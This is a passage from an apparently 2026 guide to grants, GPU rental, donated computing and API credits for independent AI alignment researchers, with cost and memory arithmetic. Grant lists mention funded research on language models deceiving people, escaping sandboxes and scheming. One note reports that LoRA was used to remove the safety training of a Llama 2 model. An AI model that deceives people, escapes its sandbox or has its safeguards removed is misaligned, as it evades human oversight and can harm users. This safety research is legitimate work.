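In the second half of 2023, for example, Rethink Priorities' AI governance team had already received a speculation grant of $175,000 when SFF recommended $402,000 from the same source. SFF deducted the earlier grant, leaving $227,000 to pay. The Topos Institute, a mathematics research nonprofit, had already received $70,000 when SFF recommended only $4,000, so it kept the $70,000 and got nothing more.

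The donor therefore carries the risk that a quick decision will later look too generous. In the 2025 round, speculation grants exceeded the final recommendations by $590,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The excess wasn't necessarily wasted, since the person who made the early grant may have known something the Recommenders didn't, or the project may have needed the money before anyone could be sure the project merited funding.

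By 2026, SFF's main round normally considered only applications that had already received a speculation grant, though a Recommender could admit others. An unknown researcher therefore usually has to persuade a speculation grantor first, which may be harder than filling in the application form.

### Lightspeed Grants

In June 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, announced Lightspeed Grants with a budget of $5 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn. Individuals, charities and companies could request between $5,000 and $5 million through a form that Lightcone said should take one or two hours. Lightcone also held weekly video calls for people who tended to put off filling in forms. Applicants without a charity could use Hack Club Bank as their fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that receives a grant on a project's behalf.

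Applicants who needed a quick answer could ask to be considered for a "venture grant", Lightspeed's name for a speculation grant, and hear within 14 days. Everyone else would hear in 30 to 60 days, around the start of August. One commenter thought a name like Lightspeed should mean money within about a day. Another asked why applicants should believe the dates when other funders in effective altruism had missed theirs. Habryka said he was quite confident about August but less sure of the 14-day promise, because the venture grantors might reject a lot of people.

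Lightspeed received about 600 requests. Applicants' default requests totaled roughly $150 million, an average of $250,000 each, and their maximum requests totaled roughly $350 million. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of projects that he would have funded by the standards he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and guessed that he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. He expected to distribute between $5 million and $10 million. Lightspeed ultimately recommended $9.62 million, which was nearly twice the original budget but about 6% of the default requests.

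On July 29, Lightcone emailed more than 200 applicants who had asked for both kinds of review to say that venture granting was over and that they should expect a final decision around August 14. Applications had closed on July 6, so the email came 23 days later, well past the planned 14. Habryka later remembered that everyone had heard about venture grants within two weeks, which seems inconsistent with the July email unless applicants had also received an earlier answer.

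Applicants on the ordinary route waited about five weeks from the deadline, longer than the LTFF's median of 29 days. But Lightspeed had given a date and came close to it, which may matter more than speed to someone planning around a lease or a job offer. One applicant later praised the communication for this reason. Another, who had proposed wastewater testing in Nigeria, heard nothing for months because the email sent on August 8 had bounced.

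#### The two tranches

Lightspeed made its awards in two tranches. The amounts published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund total about $5.67 million in the first tranche and $3.95 million in the second, spread over 95 recipients. Of these, 66 were to receive less than $100,000 from Lightspeed.

The first tranche was close to the $5 million Lightcone had planned. The second probably came from the extra money that, according to Habryka, let Lightcone reverse some rejections after the round. Twenty-seven recipients received nothing from the first tranche.

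Three awards to individual researchers show how the parts combined:

| Researcher and subject | First tranche | Second tranche | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farnik, interpretability | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Nabeshima, interpretability | $69,900 | $19,000 | $88,900 |
| Bloom, trajectory models | $0 | $52,000 | $52,000 |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Joseph Bloom's award is the most striking of the three because all $52,000 depended on money that arrived late. Lightspeed might have given him nothing if it had only had its original budget.

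Lightspeed and SFF held their rounds at the same time, with different evaluators but many of the same applicants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. To avoid paying for a project twice, SFF waited for Lightspeed's amounts and used them in its own calculation. Any speculation grant an applicant held could replace Lightspeed's second tranche but not its first. Orthogonal, an alignment research group, had a speculation grant of $275,000 and was due $438,000 from the first tranche and $55,000 from the second. The speculation grant replaced the second tranche, so Orthogonal received $713,000 in total.

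MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, got no extra money from the round because its existing speculation grant of $885,000 exceeded the $345,818 that Lightspeed and SFF together recommended. Across the four recipients with this kind of overlap, about $450,000 of Lightspeed's $9.62 million added nothing to the money they already had.

#### Why there was no second round

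Habryka said funding for Lightspeed's own operations was one of the main obstacles. Lightcone had paid five evaluators honorariums of $20,000 and spent about eight months of staff time on the round, much of it Habryka's own. He thought further rounds would need about $500,000 a year. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone it would support only its work on LessWrong, and that support soon ended too. Habryka added that giving away millions of dollars while being sued by FTX was a bad combination.

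So money to give away and good applicants were not enough without someone to pay the running costs. A running cost of $500,000 on a $10 million round is 5%, which isn't unusual, but donors who were happy to fund researchers were apparently less willing to fund the work of choosing them.

### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund avoids most of this by dividing grant decisions among people with other jobs, called regrantors. It gives each regrantor a budget, typically $100,000 or more for a year, and hopes they will spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up decisions. The regrantor alone decides whom to fund and how much to give. Manifund publishes the project description and the regrantor's reasons, checks that it can legally make the grant, and sends the money. According to Manifund, the payment can arrive within a week of the recommendation if a project needs it that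 quickly.

Applicants can post proposals on Manifund's website, and regrantors can also approach people who haven't applied. Manifund had raised $2.25 million for its 2025 programme when it announced the first ten regrantors. They included Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of models at Google DeepMind; Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research; and Joel Becker of METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Manifund mostly avoids choosing professional grantmakers as regrantors, because they could direct money to good projects without its help.

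By mid-2026, regrantors had made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,400, less than half the LTFF's average. In Manifund's 2025 cycle, which ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, regrantors made 146 grants and spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. More than half of these grants were below $10,000.

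Some of the smaller grants are exactly what a lone researcher needs:

- $3,000 from Hobbhahn to demonstrate language models deceiving people and getting out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs
- $7,000 from Hobbhahn to study a link between a model's awareness and its misbehaviour after training
- about $21,000 in three payments, from Becker and Manifund's Austin Chen, for a pseudonymous researcher's "model tinkering"
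- $600 from Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, so that someone could present a poster in Tokyo

However, the eight projects that received the most money were organisations or teams, and together they received about $1.1 million of the $2.0 million. One was a film about people gradually losing control to AI. Forethought, which researches how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Hobbhahn had wanted to fund individuals working on scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims, but he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure. He said this wasn't the sort of grant he had intended to make.

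One likely reason is that five grants of $5,000 take more time to find and write up than one grant of $25,000 to an organisation the regrantor already knows. Kidd and Chen made many small grants and together account for nearly half of the 146. Three of the ten people in the first announcement made none.

These figures cover only what regrantors gave. Manifund also lets the public donate to projects, and the total on an applicant's page includes both regrants and public donations. Lightcone Infrastructure, for instance, had raised $238,000 there, of which $135,000 came from regrantors in the 2025 cycle.

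### BlueDot's rapid grants

BlueDot Impact makes smaller grants. Its first 77 rapid grants averaged about $650, enough to rent one GPU for nearly a week at $3.99 an hour. That won't cover living expenses, but it can be all a student or someone with a job needs to finish an experiment they have already started.

BlueDot later capped these grants at $10,000, about fifteen times the early average. A grant of that size would cover the compute and tokens in the earlier six-month example several times over, but less than two months of the researcher's pay.

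Quick decisions are also easier to defend when the sums are small. If someone whose time is worth $100 an hour spends ten hours reviewing a $650 request, the review costs more than the grant. BlueDot can accept being wrong fairly often, as long as a reasonable number of the experiments get finished. A $200,000 grant would be harder to justify this way.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure returned to grantmaking in July 2026 with Lightcone Commons, which was to run a round every three months. This time it charges funders a fee of 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. On a $20 million round, that would bring Lightcone $600,000 and the evaluators up to $400,000. If rounds stay near that size and large donors don't get too much of a discount, the fee more than covers the cost that Habryka cited in explaining why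 Lightspeed wasn't repeated.

The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, invited anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year to join as a funder, and put the first round's expected total at about $20 million. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, were to be among the largest contributors. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to add about $2 million each, and the rest would come from smaller or anonymous donors. Funders can read the applications and most of the evaluations before committing money, and can leave without giving. Once they confirm their final amounts, they must pay within two months or Lightcone will bar them from later rounds.

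The application has four required parts: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and practical details. Applicants can edit it after submitting. Individuals can apply, and the platform provides a fiscal sponsor if their work counts as charitable. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns that the platform probably can't pay people in Russia or India. By default, funders, evaluators and people with budgets for quick grants can all read an application, so applicants don't have to write to each of them separately. Lightcone also imported recent applications from the LTFF and Manifund.

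For urgent cases, a funder can give someone a budget for direct grants, which work much like speculation grants. If that person pays a researcher $10,000 now and the next round awards the researcher $30,000, $10,000 of the award goes back into the person's budget and the researcher receives the other $20,000. Lightcone planned only a few direct grants for the first round. In later rounds, it aims to pay most successful applicants at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

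The first round closed to applications on August 22, with recommendations due around October 22 and payment within about a month after that. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were decided and published a report on them. The $20 million figure is the forecast from July, not the result. An applicant who just missed the August deadline could expect an answer around January 22, five months later, unless someone with a direct-grant budget funded them sooner.

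### Acquaintances, conflicts and short reviews

These funders rely heavily on personal knowledge. Manifund wants regrantors to make "local" grants within their own networks and suggests they ask friends or colleagues for leads. It prefers grantees whom large funders overlook, so it found Evan Hubinger's grant to MATS less exciting than grants to the people he was mentoring there.

There is a good argument for letting mentors fund their own students. A mentor has watched the student work for months and may know more about them than a committee could learn from a form and a reference. But the mentor also benefits if the project goes well, and may find it awkward to refuse. In May 2026 Nanda gave $19,000 to a project titled "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which appears to come from the group he mentors. That may well have been the best available use of the money, but he had a stake in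 the work he was judging, and other students with equally good ideas may not have had a mentor with a budget.

Manifund's main reply is that its grants are public. Some regrantors use their write-ups to declare conflicts of interest. Lauren Mangla, for example, noted beside her $50,000 grant to Lightcone that her organisation was working with Lightcone on new projects. Becker wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney to which he gave $150,000. Readers can take these disclosures into account, which they can't do when a committee publishes only a name and an amount. Still, declaring a conflict is no substitute for a second opinion, and some of the entries for even the largest projects give no reasons.

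Manifund also argues that one person who is responsible for a grant will take risks that a committee would avoid, and that people whose grants turn out well should get larger budgets. Adjusting budgets this way only works if somebody checks how the grants turned out. Budgets come up for renewal every year, but a small experiment may take a year to produce anything useful, so until then renewals have to depend on the regrantor's reputation.

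A round with several evaluators has more chances to catch a mistake, but it can involve personal ties too. Lightspeed recommended $197,659 for the LTFF, which Habryka helped to manage while his organisation was running Lightspeed. The published table doesn't show which evaluators recommended the grant. SFF lets Recommenders publicly mark a grant they object to, and nobody did so in that round. Such a mark doesn't stop a grant, and Lightcone Commons doesn't let anyone block another funder's grant either.

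A slow round doesn't guarantee a careful reading either. In 2026 SFF asked each Recommender for about 30 hours, and more than 200 applications remained after the first filter. Divided equally, that is about nine minutes per application, with no time left for meetings. The evaluator who had served four times said he always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and that the process was visibly breaking down under the load.

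Lightcone Commons deals with this by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their field. Staff first read and sort every application. Evaluators who know a subject can then spend longer on it, but nobody has to examine every application closely, so an unknown applicant in an unfashionable area could easily go without a proper reading. The evaluators' 2% also rewards them for attracting funders' money, whether or not the grants work out. An evaluator who persuades funders to move $1 million earns $20,000. Lightcone is counting on open disagreement to limit this problem, since evaluators can criticise one another and funders can read the exchanges before choosing whom to follow. Evaluators may use pseudonyms, which makes their personal ties harder to check, though Lightcone expects funders to trust pseudonymous evaluators with less money.

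For a grant of a few thousand dollars, it is probably sensible to accept most of these problems and look at the results afterwards. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund promised a full review of past regrants. It later calculated that the early grant to Timaeus justified the cost of the whole programme, but this calculation covers only one of 201 projects, and the one most likely to make the average look good.

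## Rented GPUs, free notebooks and donated computing time

To run an open-weight model, an independent researcher first needs a GPU with enough memory. This memory is separate from the rest of the computer's, and it has to hold the model and whatever the experiment adds. A slow GPU only makes an experiment take longer, but one with too little memory stops it with an error, often in the first minute. The researcher then has to find a GPU with more memory, a smaller model or a program that uses less memory.

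### How much memory a model needs

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + working memory

Most open-weight models store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB of memory. Researchers can reduce this by quantising the model, which means rounding its parameters to fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the same model takes slightly more than 3.5 GB. Rounding changes the model slightly, so someone who finds an odd pattern in a quantised model's activations ought to check that it also appears at 16 bits.

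Working memory is easy to underestimate. While a model generates text, the program stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. For Llama 2 7B, these results take about half a megabyte per token. One 4,000-token conversation needs about 2 GB, and sixteen at once need about 34 GB, more than twice as much as the model.

Saving activations takes a lot of disk space. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each outputs 4,096 numbers per token. Saving all of them at 16 bits takes about 262 GB for a million tokens. A single layer takes about 8 GB, so researchers usually save only a few layers or analyse the activations as the model produces them and then discard them.

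Training a model takes far more memory than running it. An optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights, and the standard one, Adam, stores two running averages for every parameter. Training programs also usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, because 16-bit rounding would erase many of the smaller changes.

| What the GPU holds | Bytes per parameter | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
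| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients at 16 bits | 2 | 14 GB |
| Copy of the weights at 32 bits | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of recent gradients | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of recent squared gradients | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total before working memory | 16 | 112 GB |

Many rented GPUs have 80 GB of memory, so this recipe needs either two of them and software to split the model between them, or a newer card with more memory, such as Nvidia's H200 with 141 GB. Some recipes use less memory, but most people with one GPU train only a small part of the model instead.

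### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to do this. Researchers at Microsoft introduced it in 2021. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. Llama 2 7B has 128 matrices of W's size in the parts that relate tokens to one another. Adding a LoRA pair to each gives 16.8 million trainable numbers, about 0.25% of the number in the full model.

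Only those numbers need gradients and optimiser averages. At 16 bytes each, they take 0.27 GB, so fine-tuning needs about 14.3 GB, excluding working memory, compared with 112 GB for full training. If the researcher also quantises the frozen weights to 4 bits, the total falls to about 3.8 GB, which leaves room for working memory even on a free notebook's GPU.

LoRA saves much less computing than memory, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model and the gradients have to pass back through the frozen weights. It also greatly reduces the disk space needed to keep many versions of a model. Twenty LoRA versions at 16 bits take about 0.7 GB, compared with 280 GB for twenty full copies. This helps someone who wants, for example, to compare twenty mixtures of honest and dishonest training examples.

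The disadvantage is that a rank-16 change can alter each matrix in only 16 independent directions, though this is often enough to teach or remove a habit. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster*, the home page of the San Francisco nonprofit's computing service, lists a project that used LoRA to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Such a success shows that the change is possible, but a failure is harder to interpret because a higher rank or full training might have worked.

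### Free notebooks

The cheapest way to use a GPU is through a hosted notebook, a web page where a researcher writes code in short blocks and runs it on the provider's computer. Google offers notebooks with free GPUs on Colab and on Kaggle, its data-science competition site.

According to Google's *Colaboratory Frequently Asked Questions*, a free notebook can run for at most 12 hours, and Google may end it sooner. Google doesn't publish its usage limits, changes them over time and favours people actively typing code over those who leave a job running. It deletes idle machines, along with any files the researcher hasn't copied elsewhere. Most people save to Google Drive, which can time out if a folder holds too many items, and this can soon happen when a program writes one file per prompt.

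Paying helps, but it doesn't guarantee a particular GPU. With Pro+, the most expensive individual plan, a notebook can run continuously for up to 24 hours if the user has enough prepaid units. Anyone who uses up their units goes back to the rules for free users.

Google says the GPUs available on Colab vary, but doesn't name them. Hivenet, a company that sells computing, says free users mainly get an Nvidia T4 with about 15 GB of usable memory. A 7-billion-parameter model would nearly fill that memory at 16 bits, leaving no room for a long prompt, but it fits easily at 4 bits. The T4 dates from 2018 and has no hardware support for bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most recent models use, so researchers sometimes have to convert a model to another format and check whether it still works properly.

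Kaggle's allowance is more predictable. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, puts it at 30 or more GPU-hours a week, and Kaggle has long capped a single GPU session at 12 hours. Users could choose either one P100 (a 2016 card with 16 GB of memory) or two T4s. To use the combined memory of two T4s for one model, a program has to split the model between them, which many libraries now do automatically.

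It is less clear whether Kaggle retired the P100 in September 2026, as reported. Google Cloud's *NVIDIA P100 end of support* says that customers can't create or use anything that runs on a P100 after September 15, 2026. Kaggle isn't on its list of affected services, but it probably gets its cards from the same supply, so retirement is likely.

The date may not matter much, because the P100 was already failing with Kaggle's standard software. A bug report in Kaggle's code repository, *Pytorch CUDA P100 GPU Incompatibility* (2026), showed in March that the installed version of PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, required a newer card. Another user, in *Getting an error while running my code on P100 GPU on Kaggle*, described code that had worked two days earlier, failed on the P100 and then ran normally on the two T4s. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) says that from version 2.15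 anyone using a card of that generation will have to build the library themselves. The T4 is recent enough not to be affected, but Google Cloud will retire it on August 1, 2027. Google Cloud's notice names the business version of Colab but doesn't mention the free one or Kaggle.

Kaggle's 30 free hours a week on two T4 GPUs are worth roughly $24 for generating text one prompt at a time. The speed of that task depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read its own memory, and an H100, the standard data-centre GPU of 2023 and 2024, reads about ten times as fast as a T4. The free hours are therefore equivalent to about six on an H100, which cost $3.99 each in the earlier budget. The service is still useful to someone without a grant or a suitable bank card, and for finding bugs before paying for anything. But if a funded researcher spends an afternoon each week working around its limits, that time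 is worth more than the $24 saved.

### Renting a GPU

A researcher can rent GPUs from a large cloud company such as Amazon or Google, from a smaller GPU specialist, or through a marketplace such as Vast.ai, where many owners list their machines. Marketplaces tend to be cheaper, but the machines vary in reliability, and a stranger may have physical control of them, so it makes sense to keep API keys and sensitive data off them. Large clouds are more uniform, but they often make new customers request permission to use GPUs, which can take days. The example project's 300 GPU-hours cost $807 on the cheaper of Runpod's two services and $1,317 on the other.

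Most providers sell the same GPU on several terms. On-demand rental lasts until the customer stops it. Interruptible rental costs less, but the provider can take the machine back at short notice. Interruptible rental works well for many short runs, or for a long run that regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state. With hourly checkpoints, an interruption loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. LoRA also helps because its checkpoints are smaller, at about 0.2 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about 84 GB for full training.

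A reserved GPU costs less per hour, but the customer commits to months or years. Reserving one H100 for a year at $2.35 an hour costs $20,586. This is cheaper than renting on demand at $3.99 an hour only if the researcher uses the GPU for more than 59% of the year, and the example project would use it for about 3%.

Providers charge for a rented GPU whenever the machine is on, even if it is idle. Leaving one on from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning costs $251 at $3.99 an hour, about a fifth of the example's computing budget. Stopping the machine ends the GPU charge, but the provider usually keeps charging for the disk until the customer deletes it, which also deletes the files. Many researchers therefore write and test their code with a tiny model on a laptop or free notebook, and rent the large GPU only for the real run.

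### The price rise of 2026

Renting GPUs became more expensive in early 2026, mainly for buyers who sign contracts. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. It attributes the rise largely to demand for AI agents such as Claude Code, and to expensive memory chips, which raised the price of servers and led some operators to delay new capacity.

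On-demand providers, by contrast, set a fixed price and rarely change it, so in a shortage they tend to sell out. The price history beside SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an on-demand range for an H100 of $2.20 to $3.00 an hour from October 2025 to January 2026, then "Sold Out" for February, March and April. The firm's composite index, which averages prices across clouds and marketplaces, gave little sign of the shortage. It stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, and its latest reading is $2.82. Runpod's newest list prices for its two services are $2.69 and $4.39, the second of which is well above the old on-demand range.

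SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has some interest in making the market look dramatic. Its evidence is also mostly about large buyers. When it looked for 64 GPUs, half the providers it asked had none, but a researcher who needs only one can use leftover capacity that is too small to be useful to a company. By late summer, Vast.ai's *August 2026 Product Update* (2026) was advertising hundreds of newer B200 GPUs by the hour. This is a seller's claim, but it suggests that small renters could still find GPUs.

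For a small project, waiting for a GPU probably costs more than the price rise. If on-demand rental had gone up by the same 65 cents an hour as the contract price, 300 GPU-hours would have cost $195 more, about half a percent of the example's total budget. At Gleave's rate of $50 an hour for a junior researcher's time, four hours spent looking for an available GPU would cost $200.

### Donated clusters

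Donated computing can save thousands of dollars, but most of it goes to people affiliated with an institution. Google's TPU Research Cloud has been one exception, accepting hobbyists as well as academics through a web form. It lends TPUs, chips that Google designed for machine learning, typically for about 30 days at first, with extensions on request. Google expects recipients to share their results. The TPUs are free, but storage and other cloud services may not be. Software is often a bigger problem than these fees, because most tools for studying a model's internals are built for PyTorch and Nvidia GPUs. A researcher could spend much of the first month adapting code.

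The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran the donated cluster closest to alignment research. It offers free time on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, but no longer accepts outside applications. By its own count, the cluster has supported about 100 papers and more than 150 users. An earlier form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was already closed in April 2025, and on it CAIS described applications as primarily for professors. All 16 collaborators CAIS names are professors, including David Krueger, whose Cambridge laboratory was short of GPUs when the LTFF supported it.

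The cluster also seems to have shrunk. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* listed 256 GPUs in 2025, but the home page now lists 80. Users join a queue that favours jobs needing few GPUs, and the center's *New Project Approval Form* limits each job to 48 hours unless the user has special permission. People in training programmes and others early in their careers could get limited access to smaller parts of the cluster. An outsider's only plausible way to get access today is to work with someone who already has an account.

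The US government's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is larger and still accepts proposals. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, and government laboratories and companies contribute computing, models and data. The rules in NAIRR Pilot (2025) require everyone on a project to work through an eligible organisation physically based in the US and to use an institutional email address, but they don't require US citizenship. Microsoft, one of the contributors, lists universities, nonprofits, public agencies and small companies with federal grants as eligible, but not unaffiliated individuals. A small alignment nonprofit could apply, and a researcher whose grant comes through a US charity might be able to apply if the charity agreed to act as host.

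The application is under three pages long, and at least two reviewers read it. The reviewers meet roughly monthly, and a committee of providers then matches the successful projects to machines. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* says that proposals sent by the 15th get an answer by the end of the month, and that projects last 12 months. But NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* said in 2024 that an answer could take three months because of the number of requests. A researcher on a six-month grant could spend half the money before the computing started.

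The NAIRR pilot had been due to expire in January 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). In September, however, NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The centre will receive $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). That is $7 million a year to run the portal, support users and coordinate providers, and the GPUs have to come from elsewhere. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, or around 30 a month across every subject that uses AI.

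### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers access to models that are already running. It keeps one copy of a model in memory and lets many people experiment on it at once, whereas a researcher on an ordinary cluster has to load a private copy, even for an experiment that takes a few seconds. A team at Northeastern University built NDIF with a $9 million grant from the NSF, and it runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

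The researcher writes a short program with NNsight, a free software library, specifying which activations to read or change. The library turns those instructions into an "intervention graph", a record of each operation and where it connects to the model (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). The researcher's computer sends only this graph to NDIF. NDIF's server inserts the operations at the right points as the model runs and returns the results the researcher asked to save.

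In one example, a program runs Llama 3.1 8B on the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three of the numbers inside layer 16 to 10, and the model's next word becomes "lie". One setting determines whether the program runs on the researcher's own GPU or on NDIF. A researcher can therefore develop a method on a small model in a free notebook, then try it on a model far too big for any GPUs they could afford to rent alone.

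Access to NDIF is free, but the eligibility rules aren't entirely clear. NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the government-funded computing to research and educational users with a US affiliation or collaborator, but *Get Started* offers a free key and says that all the hosted models are "open for public use". An unaffiliated researcher can register and try, though one outside the US would be wise to find a US collaborator before planning a project around NDIF.

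Researchers can use NDIF without writing a proposal or waiting for a review, but they are limited to the models it can load. These include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. At 16 bits, the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, takes 810 GB, most of the memory in a machine with eight H200 GPUs. NDIF therefore can't keep many models of that size ready at once. In autumn 2025, it invited users to test a system for loading other models on request (NDIF, 2025). The service suits brief experiments better than long training runs because users share the same copy of each model.

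Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF because they thought researchers were studying models that were too weak. They compared the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers on model internals with the best available, using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%. They partly blame the cost and engineering involved in running larger models. That is plausible, but they also had a service to promote, and some researchers choose a small model because it is easier to analyze completely. The survey stops in 2024, before NDIF's free service could have made much difference.

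### Matching the experiment to the hardware

The estimates below assume short texts and ordinary software. Long prompts or many simultaneous conversations can move an experiment down a row.

| Hardware | Experiments that fit | What usually fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Free notebook with a T4 | Running or LoRA-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits; recording activations of a 3-billion one at 16 bits | Memory, then session length |
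| One rented 80 GB GPU | LoRA on 30 billion parameters at 16 bits or 70 billion at 4 bits; full training of 3 billion | Memory |
| Two to eight 80 GB GPUs, rented or donated | Full training of 7 billion parameters; running 70 billion at 16 bits | Engineering time, or the queue on a shared cluster |
| NDIF | Reading and changing the activations of hosted models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters | The model isn't available |

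Limits on free notebooks matter most for repeated experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a model on twenty versions of a dataset, and each run takes three hours on a T4. Each run fits in a session, but running all twenty one at a time takes 60 hours, which is two weeks of Kaggle's allowance. A rented H100 might finish them in about six hours for $24, and the researcher could correct a mistake the same day.

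Engineering time becomes the main cost once a model no longer fits on one GPU. Laboratories with 80 GB cards can manage models of up to 70 billion parameters, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, but a 530-billion-parameter model needs about 1 TB of memory spread over several machines. The researcher has to divide the model, synchronize the GPUs and make the experiment's code work with the divided model. Two eight-hour days of this work at $50 an hour cost $800, as much as 200 GPU-hours at $4 each. A small grant might cover the rental but not the time needed to get the experiment working.

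## API credits and the terms attached to them

Rented GPUs and NDIF only help with open-weight models. To study Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, which are closed, a researcher needs an account with the company and money for tokens. Anyone in a supported country can normally buy tokens with a bank card. All three companies also give some researchers free API credits, but they differ in who can apply.

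### Who can get free credits

Anthropic's programme supports work on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), staff evaluate applications on the first Monday of each month and normally add $1,000 to a successful applicant's account, or more in rare cases. The form asks about the team and the research topic. The published rules don't mention a university or employer, so someone working alone can apply.

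Applicants' chances are hard to estimate. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, and sometimes thousands in a single week, but doesn't publish how many it approves. It doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants or explain its reasons, so someone who hears nothing shortly after the monthly review should assume they were rejected.

OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after 12 months. Under the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be actively affiliated with an academic institution or other research organisation, or apply as a nonprofit that does research. This excludes many independent researchers, even though OpenAI says it especially wants to support people with limited financial and institutional resources. A fiscal sponsor probably wouldn't make them eligible, because a charity that only handles the money does no research of its own.

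OpenAI's API credits can take months to arrive. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually receive their credits four to six weeks after the review ends. Someone who started a six-month project on July 1 and applied that day might get the credits in early November, with about two months left. The credits also stay with the institution named in the application, so a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again.

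Google's equivalent is for academics. Under *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, faculty, staff and doctoral students can apply for credits and higher rate limits, which let an account send requests faster. Google doesn't state how much credit it gives. The terms were unchanged in a newer version that Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that keeps copies of Google's documentation, saved in June 2026. Google has separately offered doctoral students up to $1,000 to spend on its cloud service, again only through an academic or nonprofit research institution.

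| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual award | $1,000 | Up to $1,000 | Not stated |
| Affiliation | Not mentioned | Research organisation or nonprofit | Academic institution |
| Review | Monthly | Quarterly | Monthly |
| Expiry | Not stated | 12 months | Not stated |
| Models | Standard public models | Public models | Not specified |

An unaffiliated person can therefore realistically apply only to Anthropic. If Anthropic turns them down, they can buy the same tokens with a small cash grant, such as the ones BlueDot makes for API credits.

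### What $1,000 buys

The example project earlier spent $400 on tokens, so $1,000 would cover it two and a half times. For short questions it goes a long way. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a question of 500 tokens with a 300-token answer costs:

(500 × $4 + 300 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.008

So $1,000 pays for 125,000 questions. At 50 requests a minute, a program would need about 42 hours to send them all.

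Whether that is enough depends on how small an effect the researcher wants to detect. Suppose a model flatters its user in 10% of answers under one prompt and 12% under another. With 1,000 answers to each prompt, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance tends to move it) is about 1.4 percentage points, so a 2-point gap could easily be luck. With 10,000 answers to each, the standard error falls to about 0.44 points and the gap is clear. That larger comparison costs $160, and the credits would pay for six such comparisons. The calculation assumes many different questions, because a researcher would learn little about the model's behavior elsewhere from 10,000 answers to the same question.

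Models that reason before answering cost more per question. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, each question costs $0.048, so $1,000 buys about 20,800 questions. Agentic runs use up credits even faster.

### Fellowships with larger allowances

The companies give far more to people they select for full-time fellowships. Anthropic advertised about $15,000 a month in computing for fellows starting in May and July 2026, plus a stipend of $3,850 a week. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a listing for its students, a fellowship lasts four months, so the computing allowance comes to about $60,000, or sixty of the ordinary $1,000 awards. The monthly $15,000 would pay for nearly 1.9 million short questions, or keep five H100s running continuously at $3.99 an hour each.

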